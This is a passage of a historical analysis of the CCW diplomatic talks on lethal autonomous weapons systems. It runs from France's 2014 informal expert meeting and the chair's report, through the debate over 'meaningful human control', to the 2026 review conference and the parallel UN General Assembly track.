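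The mandate's reference to emerging technologies favoured the American reading, and the agenda included a talk on existing systems by Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security. Still, the ICRC had the better method, because claims about machines that do not exist are very hard to check, as the Arkin debate had shown, while an air defence crew can at least describe what it controls. Scharre illustrated how near some of the questions were. He said that 23 countries were developing armed drones, and that programmers were already writing code for what a drone should do if it lost contact with its operator. It could return home, strike a fixed target or switch to surveillance, and someone had to decide whether it could also defend itself.

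### The military session

The speakers in Simon-Michel's own session showed little enthusiasm for the weapons. Madiot, a French lieutenant-colonel, told delegates that no one was planning to deploy them. He expected them to be expensive and thought they were very unlikely to be used in populated areas where soldiers need to win people over. Richter, a retired German colonel, thought that autonomous weapons did not create a new capability. Hagerott, of the US Naval Academy, saw short-term benefits but feared that human control would erode over time. He proposed limiting the number of machines, restricting those smaller than a person, and banning robots that impersonate people.

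Governments were more divided. The Czech Republic assumed that armies would deploy LAWS because the weapons would be efficient and reduce military losses. Pakistan feared an arms race and suggested that states facing such weapons might turn to nuclear ones to counter them. In his oral summary, Simon-Michel mentioned a possible reduction in civilian harm, but he said more about the risks and concluded that the subject needed further talks.

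### Where governments stood by Friday

Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban during the week. None of the five was a leading developer of the technology. No government said openly that it was pursuing fully autonomous weapons, although Israel and the Czech Republic saw possible advantages in them.

Meaningful human control attracted much wider support. Germany spoke of an "emerging consensus" on it, according to Just Security's *Governments Conclude First (Ever) Debate on Autonomous Weapons*. India considered the concept vague and wanted more discussion of it. The United States objected that the phrase did not capture all the human activity involved in developing and using a weapon. Pakistan would not accept meaningful human control as a substitute for a ban.

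Governments probably agreed less than they appeared to. Ireland said that control had to be effective and not just nominal, a distinction on which governments could easily disagree. Williams warned at a side event that the apparent consensus might be a tactic to reassure campaigners and drag out the process.

No government that spoke on Friday objected to continuing the talks. UN Geneva's *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes* (2014) quotes Simon-Michel as finding "a real interest in continuing to explore the issue at the CCW". Russia and China said they would give their positions in November, and India was content to repeat the same mandate. Pakistan wanted formal negotiations. Switzerland wanted the talks to stay informal, with several sessions a year, and suggested that governments consider a more collective kind of report or one that allowed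 for recommendations.

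## The chair's report and what came of it

On the last afternoon of the meeting, Friday 16 May 2014, delegates received a four-page draft of Simon-Michel's report and accepted it with almost no changes. According to Wareham, Simon-Michel added the missing word "informal" to the title and the four states to the list of participants. Nobody debated the contents, for which the chair alone was responsible. Governments had given their closing statements only that morning, so he must have written much of the draft beforehand or very quickly. The final version, CCW/MSP/2014/3, is dated 11 June 2014.

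### What Simon-Michel reported

Wareham reproduces Reaching Critical Will's summary of the report. The group's parent organisation belonged to the campaign. According to this summary, Simon-Michel wrote that most delegations understood the weapons better after the meeting but thought it too early to decide where the talks should lead or to agree on a definition. He nonetheless identified the capacity to select and engage a target without human intervention as a key element of autonomy, much as Heyns and the Pentagon had.

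Some speakers wanted to measure autonomy by objective criteria, such as how well a system perceives its surroundings and whether it can perform pre-programmed tasks without further human action. The second criterion would also cover many merely automatic machines, which France wanted to exclude. Boulanin and Grip quote a passage from the report on experts who described "different levels of autonomy" that depended on how far people were engaged with the system, its environment, its function and the complexity of its tasks. If these experts were right, inspecting a weapon would not be enough to classify it.

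On ethics, he recorded doubts that a machine could acquire the moral reasoning and judgment that humanitarian law requires, or that anyone could program values into it. Other speakers had argued that a commander or operator would still decide whether to use force. On the military side, some expected the weapons to transform warfare, while others saw little interest in deploying them because armies need to keep control of their operations. Many stressed practical risks, including cyberattack, unpredictable behaviour and difficulty working alongside other systems.

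The report was four pages long and had little room for the arguments behind these points. On accountability, for example, the German law professor Thilo Marauhn had told the meeting that the decisive moment is the launch of the attack, and that the programmer, commander or supervisor would remain subject to the law. ICRAC replied that this treats the launch as the final human decision, when the weapon's purpose is to let a machine decide later. Sweden considered states legally responsible in any case. The report's summary reduces these arguments to the question of whether autonomous weapons would create an "accountability gap". Two dozen governments had registered for the meeting but did not attend, and they would have learned little more from the report than that the question had been raised.

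Simon-Michel also listed options, including exchanging information, developing best practices, placing a moratorium on research and adopting a pre-emptive ban. Campaigners were pleased that the list included a ban. Had the report been negotiated, any government opposed to a ban could have insisted on deleting that option. The list does not show how much support each option had, since only five states had called for a ban, while nearly every government that spoke on Friday wanted to keep talking.

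The phrase "moratorium on research" is not quite neutral, if it is Simon-Michel's own and not the summariser's shorthand. Austria had proposed a freeze on testing and development. A moratorium on research sounds broader, and the wording fits France's objection that a moratorium would hamper civilian work.

### Meaningful human control, from the floor to the report

Above all, campaigners wanted to find the idea of meaningful human control in the report. Wareham names Austria, Croatia, France, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Britain among the governments that stressed it, and thought only India and the United States seemed hesitant. Her own notes show that several of the ten used other words. Mexico wanted "a significant level of human control", Germany called human control "indispensable", and France wanted people to remain the only ones making the decision.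 These positions are compatible with Article 36's concept but do not amount to endorsing it.

When Biontino summed up the technical session on Friday morning, he reported "a widespread understanding that some sort of human control should always be maintained", but added that there was no clear definition of this control.

According to the summary, the report said that "many interventions" stressed that the notion of meaningful human control could be useful in addressing the question of autonomy, while others thought the concept needed further study in the CCW. A speaker could find the concept useful for organising a discussion without accepting it as a rule. "Many interventions" also doesn't necessarily mean many governments, because one delegation could speak several times, and the ICRC, invited experts and campaign members spoke too.

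By September 2014 Wareham was writing that the report "reflects this emerging consensus" around the concept, and that "many delegations" had called it useful. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* makes the same claim in nearly the same words. The wording had changed from "interventions" to "delegations", and "useful" was now treated as a sign of consensus. The phrase "emerging consensus" probably came from Germany, which had used it during the meeting. Neither campaign text quotes Simon-Michel as using it.

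The campaign's reading is right about the general principle. No government openly argued that people should give up control over the use of force, which was worth knowing in 2014. But states were not ready to accept meaningful human control as a standard. India and the United States were hesitant, and either could have blocked a decision. Only 26 of the roughly 87 governments present spoke on the last day, and the others had no text that would have forced them to object.

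The report is decent evidence of what people raised and of which views an experienced diplomat thought were widely held. His mandate required him to reflect the discussions objectively, and the delegates reading his draft had heard the same speeches. But the report cannot show that any government had committed itself. The United States could accept it and still reject the concept of meaningful human control. A negotiated sentence in favour of that concept would have been much stronger evidence, but India or the United States could have struck it out.

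### The decision of November 2014

The High Contracting Parties took up the report at their annual meeting on 13 and 14 November 2014, which Poland's ambassador, Remigiusz Henczel, chaired. Boulanin and Grip write that it had a positive reception and that most delegations that expressed a view wanted deeper discussion. They did not want the same discussion, however:

- France wanted more on the legal and technical aspects, and above all a clearer notion of autonomy.
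- The Netherlands wanted to explore what meaningful human control would require in the process of choosing and attacking targets.
- Sierra Leone suggested a hybrid forum for disarmament and human rights.
- Israel wanted states to judge each system case by case, and warned against "sweeping" statements about legality.
- India wanted to keep the discussion broad, because states had not agreed on the key terms.

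The American delegation was pleased with the turnout in May and saw "value in continuing our discussions" (*U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, 2014). Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014), of the Center for a New American Security, gave similar advice that week in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*. They considered the May talks productive in refining states' understanding, but thought the subject complicated enough to need more work. Scharre was assessing talks at which he had himself spoken.

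Russia was the notable exception. It had reserved its position in May and now voiced serious doubt about "the wisdom of continuing the discussion work on this topic". It could have ended the talks by objecting but did not, presumably because, as in 2013, the proposed mandate was too weak to be worth blocking.

The states adopted a text, reproduced by Reaching Critical Will, that provided for an informal meeting of experts of up to five days in the week of 13 to 17 April 2015. It kept the same subject and India's clause about the convention's objectives and purposes, and the chair would again report under "his or her own responsibility". The main change was the possible fifth day, which ICRAC had requested in 2013.

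Simon-Michel had expected his report to enable an "informed decision", and states decided to hold another round of informal talks. The campaign had asked for a formal Group of Governmental Experts, but this was probably not achievable that year because Russia doubted whether to hold talks at all.

### From informal meetings to a formal group

Biontino, who had led the technical session for Simon-Michel, chaired the informal meetings of April 2015 and April 2016. According to UNA-UK, the states at the second meeting went beyond a chair's summary and agreed unanimously to recommend a Group of Governmental Experts, which would "discuss and decide upon" possible recommendations. This resembled Switzerland's suggestion in May 2014 that the members consider a more collective kind of report. UNA-UK welcomed the move but thought governments could do more in the next two years than explore "options".

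The CCW's Fifth Review Conference created the group in December 2016, three years after ICRAC first suggested one. Formal status did little to speed up the talks. The CCW cancelled the group's first planned session for lack of money, so the group did not meet until November 2017. In 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The December 2021 review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate.

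In 2023 the members agreed that the group would formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let the group draft something like a treaty without agreeing that there should be one. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired this work from 2024 and wrote a "rolling text" that he revised between sessions. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of this text. A year later more than 70 did, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's own monitoring team.

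### Where the talks stood in December 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of its chair's later remarks to the preparatory committee for the next review conference. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to the Saturday, when the Dutch foreign minister announced it, and describes it as a text defining the weapons. The states had not yet published the text. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, characterised such a weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Its core is very close to what Simon-Michel had written in 2014. The group had agreed on this wording only provisionally, on the understanding that no part was settled until the whole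 text was.

The Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva from 16 November and finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reported for Reuters that the members pledged further discussions to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The campaign's own count at the conference's midpoint was 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Some formal meetings were cancelled because of Russian objections to the rules of procedure, and negotiators spent hours of the last night on a few words. The conference's chair, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, called the result a significant achievement. The ICRC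 (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Accounts differ on how far the result goes. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces a Swiss foreign ministry statement that the states agreed "to begin drafting an instrument", alongside a news report that they could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

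Meanwhile the UN General Assembly had opened a second track, where no single state has a veto. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A year later it voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold informal consultations in New York, which took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. All UN members could attend, including those outside the CCW, and they could discuss human rights and policing more easily than in Geneva. The Assembly's resolutions do not bind governments, but a majority of its members can adopt a treaty text, as they did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. After the review conference, some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the present framework.

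### Later judgements on the French initiative

Campaigners thought well of the first meeting. Wareham called it "otherwise successful" when she complained about the lack of women among the speakers. Campaign representatives had met Simon-Michel on 3 December 2013, less than three weeks after he got the mandate, to discuss his plans, and they stayed in regular contact with him and his team. The meeting was the first CCW gathering where the campaign had its own nameplate, and on the last day 14 of the 26 governments that spoke acknowledged the work of civil society.

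Later critics objected mostly to the slow pace and the consensus rule, and much less to Simon-Michel or his meeting. Their criticism is still relevant to the French initiative, because France had proposed the CCW as the forum and every government that takes part in its decisions must accept the rule. In November 2026, the rule allowed opponents of a binding treaty to limit its roughly 100 supporters to an open-ended formula. Nicole van Rooijen, the campaign's executive director, said the delay put civilians at risk, and many rights groups feared that technology would now overtake diplomacy.

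France could answer that the campaign itself called the 2013 decision historic, and that a treaty concluded elsewhere would probably have left out the United States, Russia and Israel. That would have been a good reason to start in the CCW, but it is a weaker reason to stay there after twelve years, especially if those governments keep refusing binding rules. A treaty without them could still restrain the states that joined and might put pressure on the rest, though it would not directly limit some of the most important producers.

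### What lasted from 2013 and 2014

The clearest legacy is the wording. The group's 2023 mandate, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, still referred to "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems" and placed the work in the context of the convention's objectives and purpose. The United States and Israel had defended the first phrase in November 2013, and India had added the second. The word "lethal" also survived, although the ICRC had objected in May 2014 that whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it and how vulnerable the victim is. Diplomats who need consensus have a strong incentive to reuse language everyone has already accepted, so a compromise made over a few days for a four-day meeting could last a decade.

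Simon-Michel is harder to blame for the long delay in agreeing on a description of the weapons. He reported that most delegations thought a definition premature, and Wareham's notes of the speeches largely support this. He could have given the question more time at the meeting, but this would hardly have removed the disagreement over existing weapons.

The argument over human control also continued, in different words. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) records that by September 2025 delegates were debating "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The phrase looks like a compromise between Article 36's "control" and the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", without the word "meaningful". The disagreement remained when the group finished its work in 2026. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye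 put on record that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control.
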